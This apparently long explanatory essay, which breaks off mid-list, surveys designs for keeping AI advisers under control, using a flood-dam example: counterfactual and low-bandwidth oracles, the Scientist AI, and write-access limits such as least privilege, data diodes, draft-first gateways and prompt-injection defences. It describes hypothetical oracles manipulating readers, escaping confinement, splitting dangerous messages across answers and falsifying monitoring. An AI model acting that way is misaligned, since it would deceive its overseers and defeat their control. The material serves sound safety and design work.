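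Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology, has revived the case for tools. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks people should not build such systems, and should instead build powerful tools that are certain to stay under human control. This is looser than the oracle proposal, because a tool may act as long as it lacks that full combination. For example, a pump controller that runs all night can be highly autonomous without being able to do anything except control pumps. But Aguirre also requires guaranteed control, and a system that only answers questions doesn't automatically meet that requirement. If the engineer can't tell which of 5,000 plans would kill the fish, her control over the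 choice is mostly nominal.

### How an adviser can acquire a reason to steer

An AI that only answers questions could do worse than be unhelpful. It could learn to give answers that push its readers in some direction, even if nobody intended it to.

Suppose developers reward the flood AI whenever a forecast comes true, and the agency asks it how much of the reservoir's water the dam will release by Friday. If the AI answers "almost all of it", the engineer may conclude that it foresees an enormous flood and open the gates. The forecast then comes true because she believed it. The AI gets the same reward for causing her decision as for correctly predicting one she would have made anyway.

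Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, look for reward rules that remove this incentive. They deliberately assume the worst about the machine: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement, and at least one of the messages it could send would eventually lead someone to let it out. Under the ordinary arrangement, such an oracle sends that message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two ways to change this.

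### An oracle that earns rewards only for unread answers

The *counterfactual oracle* answers every question as if nobody would ever read the answer. After the oracle has produced its output, a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, an event that Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*. An automatic scorer then waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and pays the reward. The rule is

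R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here *o* is the oracle's answer and F is the quantity it had to predict. I_E equals 1 if an erasure happened and 0 if it didn't. S is a *proper scoring rule*, so the oracle gets the highest average score by reporting the true average of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, -(F - *o*)².

For example, the agency asks how high the lake will be on Friday, and the system erases one answer in a hundred before anyone reads it. If the answer is erased, the engineer will follow the standard schedule, and the lake is equally likely to reach 30 or 34 metres. Answering 32 gives an error of 2 either way, which scores -4. Answering 30 scores 0 half the time and -16 the other half, which averages -8. Multiplied by the 1 per cent chance of erasure, these scores become -0.04 and -0.08, so 32 is the best answer. A message that would persuade the engineer to connect the AI to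 the gates earns nothing extra, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever she reads the answer and depends on the answer only when it is erased.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the rule on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors saw it, a company made 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but stayed well above zero for public ones.

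That gap is the drawback of the design. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have settled on 10.5 for the same company, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would have been accurate because publishing it raised the company's profit by 75 per cent. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which turns out to be wrong once published, but it has no incentive to influence the company's profit.

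For some purposes, the engineer needs a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. If the oracle writes "The lake will overflow on Friday if nobody reads this", she has a good reason to release water on Wednesday. The design is much worse at predicting what will happen if she follows a particular plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tries the treatment during an erasure, so that the scorer has a result to check. Similarly, the agency would have to commit to occasionally carrying out a proposed release without the oracle's advice on it.

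Erasures are also awkward in an emergency. The forecast would be hidden for one storm in a hundred, and the engineer couldn't put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle predicted that she would, it would start forecasting for a world in which she had read the second one's answer. The scorer must also be impossible to manipulate, and the question must be precise enough for a machine to mark, which rules out questions like "Is this plan fair to the farmers?"

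### An oracle with a short list of answers

A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. In the extreme case it can answer only yes or no, and it is hard to see how either word could persuade someone to release it from confinement. People read every answer, so none are erased, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards.

If the task is to pick the best item from a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

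R(o) = (|L| - r(o)) / (|L| - 1)

where |L| is the number of items on the list and r(*o*) is the rank that the chosen item turns out to have. Their example is a list of shares, with the oracle picking the one that will perform best over the next week. The flood agency might list five gauges upstream of the dam and ask which will record the highest water. If the chosen gauge comes first, the reward is (5 - 1)/4 = 1. If it comes second, the reward is 0.75, and if it comes last, 0. The oracle would prefer to send a message that gets it released, but no such message is on the list.

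The question about the gauges is a good one because the oracle's answer doesn't affect how high the river rises upstream. "Which of these five towns will evacuate first?" is a bad question, since naming a town may cause it to evacuate. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where predicting an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

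They also try to extend the method to questions that nobody can score directly, such as which research project deserves funding. The funder could support both the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This doesn't work for release schedules, because the agency has only one lake and one storm and can't run a random schedule alongside the oracle's.

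Splitting a long answer into short messages can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose the agency believes that any message of up to 5 bits (one of 32 possible answers) is safe, but its question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. It might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If the agency can't check the first half before it has the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit when someone read the whole. One oracle could do the same over several questions, so its reward must depend only on its next answer.

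The short list solves the problem of having 5,000 schedules to read. But someone had to write the five that remain, and the AI's main advantage was finding schedules nobody had thought of.

### A predictor that learns from claims without adopting them

These two designs rely on carefully chosen rewards for a goal-seeking machine. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the *Scientist AI*, which aims to avoid training a goal-seeking machine at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the team behind the proposal. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it for general readers and was published by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director.

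Bengio and colleagues attribute unintended goals in AI to two features of current training, both of which the Scientist AI would avoid. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing aims and protecting themselves. Developers then reward the models for whatever answers people approve of, including flattery.

Before the AI is trained, software would rewrite almost every sentence from a book, website or conversation as a record that somebody said it, with the source and the date. Only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven results would appear as plain statements of fact. In one of the paper's examples, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record is true even though the claim is false, so the AI can learn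 from the record without treating the claim as true.

Whenever somebody claims something, the AI must also consider whether the claim itself is true, as one possible explanation of why they said it. This is supposed to stop it from merely learning what people tend to say. The AI then estimates the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the probability of each statement after weighing all the recorded evidence:

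P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

P_0 is the *prior*, the probabilities before any evidence, which favours theories with short descriptions. D_n is the dataset of *n* records.

Suppose the prior chance that a spillway gate is cracked is one half. The dam's owner has announced that the gate is sound, twenty newspapers have copied the announcement, and a sensor has recorded an odd vibration. An AI that imitated the text it had read would have 21 statements that the gate was sound, but the twenty copies add no evidence. The owner would make the announcement 95 per cent of the time if the gate were sound and 60 per cent of the time if it were cracked. The vibration has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a sound gate and a 50 per cent chance in a cracked one. The weight for "sound" is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.024, and the weight for "cracked" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.15. The posterior chance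 of a crack is 0.15/0.174, or about 86 per cent.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement people might ask about. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network, the *Predictor*, to approximate it, using a training objective that reaches zero only when its answers match the posterior. A second component, the *Explainer*, would generate intermediate statements relevant to a question, such as "the vibration came from a passing lorry". The Predictor would estimate how likely these statements are and average over them, and an engineer could read the statements afterwards.

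They call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model it is, not on the effects those answers might have. An honest Predictor can still be badly wrong. If the sensor is faulty and nothing in the data reveals the fault, the Predictor will report a crack in a sound gate.

### Training that ignores the consequences of answers

*Consequence invariance* is the property meant to prevent steering. In practice, it means that training must never reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers lead to in the world. The Predictor may still forecast those consequences. Training can penalize it for misjudging how the engineer would react to a forecast, but can't reward it for getting her to react in a particular way.

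Besides obvious rewards, the rule bars developers from choosing between two saved versions by comparing their errors after release, since one version might have smaller errors only because it made its readers predictable. An agency would also break the rule if it tried two versions for a season and kept the one its engineers liked better. Developers can still add new observations to a later dataset, as ordinary records for a fresh round of training.

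Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when possible futures are swapped throughout the questions, provided those futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails. The exact posterior provably has this property.

In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and each published prediction influences its next step. To bring the counter to +5 from anywhere, a Predictor would have to push right whenever the counter was below 5 and left whenever it was above. Swapping left and right turns this into a push towards -5, so an invariant Predictor can't do it. It can pull towards +5 on one side only if it pulls equally towards -5 on the other, but it can push steadily towards 0, because the swap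 leaves 0 in place. The definition therefore rules out steering only where the world has a suitable symmetry. The researchers call it a strong requirement that is difficult to verify from a system's external behaviour, and they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the practical rule.

Some forecasts change what they predict, even when the Predictor has no stake in the result. Announcing that the shops will run out of bottled water, for example, may empty the shelves. The Scientist AI handles this by looking for an answer that would still be right after people had heard it. There may be more than one, since a forecast of a 5 per cent chance of a shortage might keep everyone calm and prove correct, while a forecast of 90 per cent might cause a panic and also prove correct. Separate code around the Predictor, which the designers call the *scaffold*, would choose between such answers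 by written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm, though somebody is still choosing which future to encourage. This approach improves on the counterfactual oracle because the forecast fits the world in which people read it, and on ordinary training because the rule for choosing is written down.

### The guardrail and its threshold

The scaffold also contains a *guardrail* that can withhold an answer. Designers describe a harmful event H in plain language. The Predictor estimates the chance of H if the system releases the answer and the chance if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two as *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, the system withholds it.

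Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of a fatal flood from 1 to 2 per cent raises the log-odds by about 0.70, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 1 to 1.2 per cent adds about 0.18 and passes. An answer that raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent also passes, because it adds only about 0.41, even though it makes a fatal flood ten percentage points more likely. The same α therefore allows larger increases in probability when harm is already likely than when it is rare, and an agency would have to consider this before choosing a value.

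The comparison assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that settings where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. Flood forecasting is one of those settings, because "no prediction" may be the worst thing the engineer could read at two in the morning with the lake rising.

The guardrail also brings back the question of values that the oracle was supposed to avoid. It checks only for H, so if H includes drowned people but not stranded fish, a plan that strands fish passes. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and do not claim to know how to make it well. They think H needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the Predictor's training. That seems a fair reply to the worry that a bad definition would corrupt the AI, but the guardrail would still miss any harm that H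 leaves out.

### What the safety bound assumes and concludes

A half-trained Predictor won't match the posterior exactly, and its errors might happen to form a pattern that lets harm past the guardrail. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, limits how likely training is to produce a Predictor with such errors.

A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with a system that never answered anything. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far each one scores from the posterior on the training objective. Two quantities then matter. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share within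 a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If at most one in a billion random Predictors is dangerous in every band, and training increases that share at most 1,000-fold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, by the definitions of those two quantities. The overall share is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed the highest share in any one band. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on how small the two numbers are. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and if it were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which any share satisfies.

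Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually drive healthy users into severe illness. To let that happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of -20,000.

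They warn that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The warning matters more than the figure, because mistakes in a neural network often share a cause. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that agreeing with a distressed person is always harmless could misjudge all 10,000 moments for that one reason. The chance of making all those errors would then be closer to the chance of holding the single false belief. According to the paper's appendix, something similar is possible, as the sparsity could collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that the training objective hardly penalises.

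The case for a small C_bad depends on consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. Under that condition, training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it identifies a flaw in rewarding an AI for user approval. But such an accident is possible, and nobody has measured how likely it is.

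The theorem also defines danger by the posterior's own estimates, not by what would really happen. If the records contain no sign that a gate can jam, neither the guardrail nor the definition of "dangerous" will account for jammed gates, so training could succeed completely and still leave that hazard in place.

A further assumption, separate from the theorem, is that the guardrail would keep even a perfect Predictor safe over the whole period of use. Blocking individual answers doesn't guarantee this. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would pass an answer that raised the log-odds of a flood by 0.1. A hundred such answers, if their effects added up, would raise the chance of a flood from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that for each use, designers must check or assume that risk doesn't build up this way, and they leave methods for dividing up a total risk budget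 to future work.

### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only the danger that a Predictor develops hidden aims. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as when the Predictor is misled by a faulty sensor. It also excludes people using accurate predictions for harmful ends, agents built on top of the Predictor, attacks through cleverly worded queries, deliberately skewed data, and the effects of several Predictors interacting.

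The exclusion of agents matters because LawZero wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks the actions of other companies' most advanced systems when it predicts harm, and is already researching versions that act. It also wants to use the Scientist AI to generate scientific hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not. At the reservoir, the Predictor's estimates of harm might determine, without an engineer's review, which of another AI's gate commands went through.

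They also acknowledge that the Explainer can report only what the network is able to put into words. If the network holds other information, an auditor who reads the explanations won't find it. They argue that such hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if it produces the coordinated errors that the theorem covers, so the risk again depends on the two unmeasured numbers.

### Whether anyone can build it, and when

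The paper reports no trained Scientist AI and no experiments. The software that would rewrite the data exists only as a list of requirements. The claims about accuracy hold in the limit of enough data and computing power, but the paper doesn't estimate how much that would be. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the network will learn to use "x is true" in its ordinary meaning, even on subjects where almost all of its data is people's claims, and they say this needs testing. They suggest asking the same question in two forms, one about what is true and one about what someone said, and checking whether paraphrases and translations get consistent answers.

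The theorem's two numbers are harder to test. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. R_shell concerns random networks that are as accurate as trained ones. An untrained network will almost never be that accurate by luck, so testers can't generate a large batch and count. Searching for dangerous Predictors within a band could show that a claimed value of R_shell was too low, but finding none would not prove that the value was right.

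LawZero is more confident than this in its announcement, where it calls the chance of training a dangerous system extremely small "under clearly stated conditions" and says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The second claim may be true of the training objective, since moving closer to the posterior makes the Predictor both more accurate and harder to turn to a hidden purpose. But it isn't true of a finished system that protects people by withholding answers, because people might have needed those answers.

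Timing is another reason for doubt. The Predictor in the paper would be trained from scratch, because existing language models already have the habits the design is meant to avoid. A developer would have to rewrite an enormous body of text and train a new system on it while competitors kept improving agents they could already sell. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this worry by arguing that the rewritten data lose no information, so the same computing power should in principle produce comparable abilities, and that the scaffold can run searches and use tools for the Predictor. They do not claim to have shown that current training methods can achieve this. As a cheaper first step, they suggest training an existing language model further on rewritten data with the new objective, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. The paper's guarantees would not cover such a model,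 but it would give an early indication of whether the full design was worth the expense.

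## The case for restricting write access to external data

Developers would have to train a Scientist AI from scratch, but an agency can restrict write access for an AI it already has. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend working on such restrictions. They think researchers still understand too little about the abilities and tendencies that could lead an AI to escape human control. In the meantime, owners can control where they use an AI, what it can reach and what it may do there.

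### Why a wrong change can be worse than a wrong answer

Suppose a faulty sensor leads the flood AI to conclude that the lake is two metres lower than it is. An AI with read-only access would recommend holding the water, and the duty engineer could check its figure against the gauge on the dam wall before anyone moved the gates. An AI that could operate the gates would shut them at once, and by the time she noticed the error, the lake might be too high for a gentle release.

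The mistake gets harder to find if the AI can also edit the agency's archive of lake levels. If the AI "corrected" the archive to match the faulty sensor, it would destroy the readings that showed the sensor was wrong, and the engineer who checked the next morning would see no discrepancy. So even an agency that trusts an AI to operate the gates has a separate reason not to let it edit the records people use to check its work.

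*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounting tasks. An AI that retrieves transaction records to estimate last quarter's revenue leaves them unchanged. An AI that reconciles the accounts, overwrites earlier filings and submits a tax return changes data at every step, and each change has consequences. The paper argues that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while the harms come suddenly, as when an AI deletes a company's live database.

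This pattern can mislead a manager who judges by experience. Suppose the flood AI makes 100 log entries a day, which saves staff one hour a day, and on average one entry in 100,000 wrecks the log, which takes 2,000 hours to reconstruct. Over 100,000 entries, or about 2.7 years, the agency saves 1,000 hours and can expect to lose 2,000. Yet there is a 69 per cent chance that the first year passes without a failure, and the manager would then see only the savings. Halving the error rate would bring the agency to break-even. If the agency kept a copy of the log that the AI couldn't touch, and could restore the log in 20 hours, it could expect to come out 980 hours ahead even at the original error rate.

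The argument is therefore much stronger for changes that nobody can undo than for write access in general. It also assumes that somebody checks the AI's answers before acting on them. And withholding write access does harm when the AI is right and nobody is there to act. If it predicts that the river will reach a campsite in 20 minutes but can't send a warning, the campers depend on the engineer being awake to warn them.

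### Confinement, least privilege and integrity

Computer scientists worked out many of the relevant rules in the 1970s, when people were sharing large machines and running one another's programs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. He thought engineers already knew well enough how to stop the program from reading or changing files without permission. His *confinement problem* was how to stop it from passing on the data the customer had let it read.

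Lampson observed that a program that calculates badly at least leaves the customer with wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign. He was concerned with secrecy, but the same reasoning supports limits on write access. A program that can change the customer's records may also leave no sign, because it can alter the records the customer needs to show that the outputs were wrong.

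Lampson treated confinement as something the customer imposes on a running program, rather than a trait of the program. It has to hold for any program, including one that misbehaves, so the customer doesn't need to know what the program is trying to do. The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, in which it calls no other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even routine help from the operating system counts as a call. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must itself be confined or trusted. If the flood AI uses mapping software, the agency has to confine that software too or have good reason to trust it.

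In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended giving each user and program on a shared computer only the access its job requires. This principle, called least privilege, limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. They also recommended refusing access unless a rule grants it, checking every request, and requiring two separate keys where possible. An AI that only forecasts inflow may need to read the rain gauges and nothing else. If the agency lends it the engineer's login to save time, the AI can also open the gates and delete the log. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

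Stix and colleagues apply least privilege to AI by distinguishing *affordances*, the resources and opportunities an AI could use, from *permissions*, its authorisation to use them. The agency would first ask whether the flood AI needs a connection to the gate network at all. If it does, the agency would limit what the AI may do over that connection. Before widening a permission, it would weigh the gain against the loss of human oversight. Stix and colleagues also want owners to plan for future systems that could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

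Kenneth Biba dealt directly with unwanted changes in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He ranked programs and data by how far people trust them. If i(s) is the rank of a program *s* and i(o) is the rank of a file *o*, his strict policy has two rules:

*s* may change *o* only if i(s) ≥ i(o)

*s* may read *o* only if i(s) ≤ i(o)

The write rule stops a less trusted program from altering more trusted data, and the read rule stops a trusted program from picking up errors in less trusted data and passing them on.

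Suppose the agency ranks the gate settings at 3, the flood AI at 2 and text messages from residents at 1. The AI may read the gate settings but not change them. It may not read the text messages either. This is a real loss, because a resident may be the first to know that the river has covered a footbridge. A looser version of Biba's policy lets a program read anything but lowers its rank to that of the least trusted thing it has read. After reading one text message, the AI would drop to 1 and could no longer alter anything ranked 2, such as the agency's official forecasts.

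Taken literally, the strict policy would also forbid the engineer, at rank 3, from reading the AI's recommendation. An agency that wants an AI adviser has to make an exception for her and assume that she will check the recommended figure before she enters it. Biba's rules can protect the gate settings from the AI, but they provide no way to verify that she checks.

### Firewalls and one-way links

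Something outside the AI has to enforce these rules. A firewall between the AI's computer and the gate controller, for example, checks each message against a fixed list. Many industrial controllers use a protocol called Modbus, in which code 3 reads a value from the controller's memory and code 6 overwrites one. A firewall that supports Modbus can allow code 3 and block code 6. The AI can then look up a gate's position but can't change it, whether the forbidden command comes from a sensible plan, a misunderstanding or an attacker who has taken over the AI.

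The firewall can check only what the message contains. If the agency lets the AI move a gate by up to 10 centimetres at a time, the firewall can reject a command to move it 11 centimetres, but it can't check whether moving it 8 is a good idea.

A one-way data link, often called a data diode, replaces the list with a physical limit. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't send anything back along the fibre. The flood agency would put the gate network on the sending side and the AI on the receiving side. The AI could then receive lake levels and gate positions but couldn't send commands back over the link.

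This protection has drawbacks. The AI has to show its recommendation on a separate screen, and the engineer has to copy the figure across by hand. The AI can't request a reading that the gate network doesn't already send. Since the gate network gets no confirmation that its data arrived, it may have to send everything several times. Installing the link backwards would be worse than useless, because the AI could then send commands to the gates without seeing the results.

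Researchers also use barriers to find out whether an AI is safe. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, regard containment as a tool for testing and developing very capable AI, not as a long-term solution. A container should prevent the AI from falsifying the tests and monitoring that might reveal a danger. They require the container to be sound enough that experts trust it after independent review, and broad enough to cover the different ways people might build such an AI.

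It must also be usable. If it doesn't work with researchers' normal tools, or takes too much effort to configure, Babcock and colleagues expect researchers to break something essential to security so they can get on with their work. The flood agency has the same problem on a smaller scale, because staff who must retype 40 figures from one screen to another every hour will soon ask somebody to connect the two.

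### From read-only to unrestricted access

Between an AI that can change nothing and one that can change anything, an agency has several levels to choose from.

| Level | What the flood AI may do | What limits a mistake | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Inspect readings and display a recommended release | The engineer decides whether to act on it | Staff carry out every change and may copy figures wrongly |
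| Draft-first write | Put a proposed gate schedule in a queue | A reviewer can edit or reject it before it has any effect | Reviews take time, and drafts go out of date |
| Approved write | Prepare a command that runs as soon as the engineer confirms it | Her confirmation, plus any automatic checks | The AI waits for her, and frequent requests interrupt her |
| Automatic write within fixed bounds | Adjust the release between 20 and 60 cubic metres a second | The bounds | The AI can't respond fully to an event outside them |
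| Unrestricted write | Operate any gate, edit any record and send any message | The AI's own judgement | No delay, but no limit on the damage either |

Fixed bounds are hard to choose. Suppose the agency allows the AI to raise the release by 5 cubic metres a second each hour. No single step would trouble an angler downstream, but 12 in a row would take the river from 20 to 80. The agency needs a limit on the total as well as on each step. If it sets that limit at 60 and a storm requires a release of 200, the AI has to hand over to the engineer just when the decision is hardest.

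The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to consider whether an agent can only read data or also modify it, and how easily they could reverse its changes. Scheduling a meeting carries less risk than emailing people outside the organisation. The framework recommends least privilege for agents and says people shouldn't be able to grant an agent permissions they don't have themselves. According to Mondaq's summary, it also recommends limiting agents' write access to databases.

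In its framework, IMDA asks for human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests approval for high-stakes decisions and for behaviour that looks unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. IMDA doesn't extend this to every action because it considers continuous oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale. It updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with new practices and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

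Reviewing every change is impractical during a storm. If the flood AI proposes a new gate setting every ten minutes for three days, an engineer who spends five minutes on each of the 432 drafts would need 36 hours, half the length of the storm. The agency could let small changes through automatically and send her only the large ones. She would then have time to examine those properly, as long as the agency had set the threshold between small and large correctly.

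### How a draft-first system works

In *OpenPort Protocol*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway between an AI agent and an application's data. They don't assume that the AI model is trustworthy, since it might call the wrong tool, repeat a request by accident or follow an instruction that an attacker planted in something it reads. The gateway refuses any request that no rule permits, and by default it turns a requested change into a draft for a person to review.

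The agent can see only the tools that it may use. Each tool *t* requires a set of permissions, ReqScopes(t), and the agent's account *a* holds a set, Scopes(a). The gateway shows the tool to the agent if

ReqScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a)

and no further policy forbids it. The symbol ⊆ means that the account holds every permission the tool requires. If reading the lake level requires "lake.read" and moving a gate requires "gate.write" as well, an agent that holds only "lake.read" won't find the gate tool on its list.

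An agent that wants to make a change can first request a *preflight*, in which the gateway works out the likely impact. It then calculates

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

Here *x* is the content of the request, I is the estimated impact, and C puts all the information into a standard format. H is a cryptographic hash, which turns its input into a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the input does. Suppose the preflight was for a release of 50 cubic metres a second and the agent later submits a request for 80. The codes won't match, so the gateway refuses the request where policy requires a preflight.

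A draft can also become unsafe while it waits. The engineer might approve a six o'clock release at noon, and the lake might rise sharply in between. As an optional safeguard, the gateway can store a second code, w = H(C(W(t, x))), where W is a brief record of the relevant conditions. It recalculates this code just before carrying out the change and refuses if those conditions have changed.

The agency would have to choose carefully how precisely W records the lake level. If W recorded it to the nearest millimetre, approvals would expire within minutes. An approval might remain valid after a rise of several metres if W recorded only whether the lake was above or below the spillway. A refusal is also safe only if doing nothing is safe, as with the Scientist AI's guardrail.

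Zhu and colleagues sort tools by risk. Low-risk tools mostly read data or make changes that are easy to reverse. Medium-risk tools make changes whose effects should be reversible or limited, and high-risk tools can delete records, export data in bulk or do other widespread damage. High-risk changes should require an extra confirmation. Administrators can let an agent make some changes without review, preferably for a limited time. The agency might allow this for only the six worst hours of a storm, so that the emergency permission doesn't remain in force for months afterward.

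The protocol comes with working software and tests of whether the gateway follows its rules. Those tests can't show whether reviewers recognise a bad draft. Zhu and colleagues also say the protocol doesn't protect against a malicious administrator who controls the gateway.

### An assistant for a particle detector

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup at CERN* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that would start with read-only access and later gain a few approved writes. It is designed for the Fast Interaction Trigger at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The ALICE experiment can't collect physics data without this detector, and when something goes wrong, operators have to piece together alarms, equipment readings and written procedures under time pressure.

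In the pilot, the assistant would read these sources and suggest what to do, but it couldn't carry out any control action. It would run on an isolated network with no internet connection. The drawback is that the team would have to install and maintain the whole AI model locally instead of using one that a company runs elsewhere.

Later, the assistant would offer buttons called Quick Commands. Each would run a procedure, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards, that experts had approved in advance with limits on its settings. The assistant would give its reasons and a preview of the exact operations, and an operator with the right role would have to confirm the command. A separate service would then check the command against the state of the equipment and block it if, for example, the particle beam was in an unexpected condition.

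That last check is the best part of the design because it doesn't depend on anybody's attention. An operator who clicks "confirm" without thinking still can't run a reset while a conflicting alarm is active. But the buttons cover only problems that experts foresaw. When a fault is unfamiliar and operators probably need the most help, the assistant could still only advise.

In the wider design, the assistant would also notify experts automatically by text message, email or support ticket. Mermer and colleagues call the assistant's access to equipment data and documents "read-only", but sending a message is also a form of write access. A false alarm at CERN might keep an expert up at night, while a false flood warning could lead three towns to evacuate. The team plans to measure the accuracy of recommendations and the time operators take to diagnose a fault, among other things, but the proposal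 contains no results.

### Isolated copies and limits on data flow

A draft is easier to review if the reviewer can see what it would do. Ang and colleagues would let an agent work in a *branch*, a copy of the data and software where the agent's changes don't affect the original. The flood AI could try 50 ways of reorganising the agency's records, each in its own branch. Staff could test the results, apply the best one and delete the others.

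Current databases can't copy data and test changes at the pace of an AI. In Ang and colleagues' BranchBench test, agents repeatedly copy a database, change the copy and evaluate the result. None of the five systems they tried completed it. In an exercise of 1,000 steps, Neon finished 3 per cent before it reached its limit on simultaneous copies, and DoltgreSQL finished 17 per cent in two hours. Copying the database alone isn't enough, because a program that still holds data from the old version in memory may behave wrongly with the new one. The researchers' own tool copied a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds in early tests, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing method.

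However, nobody can make a separate version of a river for testing, so the AI could try its gate schedules only in a simulation, and a good result would be only as reliable as the simulation. Ang and colleagues recognise a similar problem with outside services, which would have to offer separate versions of their data or be replaced with models of their behaviour.

They would also restrict where data may go and what an agent may produce from it, an approach they call *data flow control*. In their example, an AI that prepares tax returns may claim no more than half the cost of a meal. Every expense it records must also come from a real receipt, so the database would reject an entry for a Porsche that nobody bought.

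Building rules into database queries is more reliable than having another AI check for violations. Ang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether database queries broke a very simple rule. On 13 queries, the models took between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds and scored only 0.4 on F1, where 1 would mean no missed violations and no false alarms. Newer models may do better but would still sometimes be wrong. When the researchers built such rules into the queries, five database systems enforced them every time with almost no delay.

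The flood agency could require every lake level in its archive to come from a gauge reading. The AI then couldn't fill a gap in the record with a guess. It could still record a false level from a faulty gauge, because the rule checks where a number came from, not whether it is correct. The guarantee also ends when data leaves the database for other programs, and Ang and colleagues leave extending it to whole workflows for future research.

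### Untrusted input and the Rule of Two

An AI that reads only the agency's gauges may be safe with permissions that would be dangerous for one that also reads messages from the public. Someone can hide an instruction in a message, and a language model may obey it. This is *prompt injection*, which Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes as an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Until developers can reliably detect it, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

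- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

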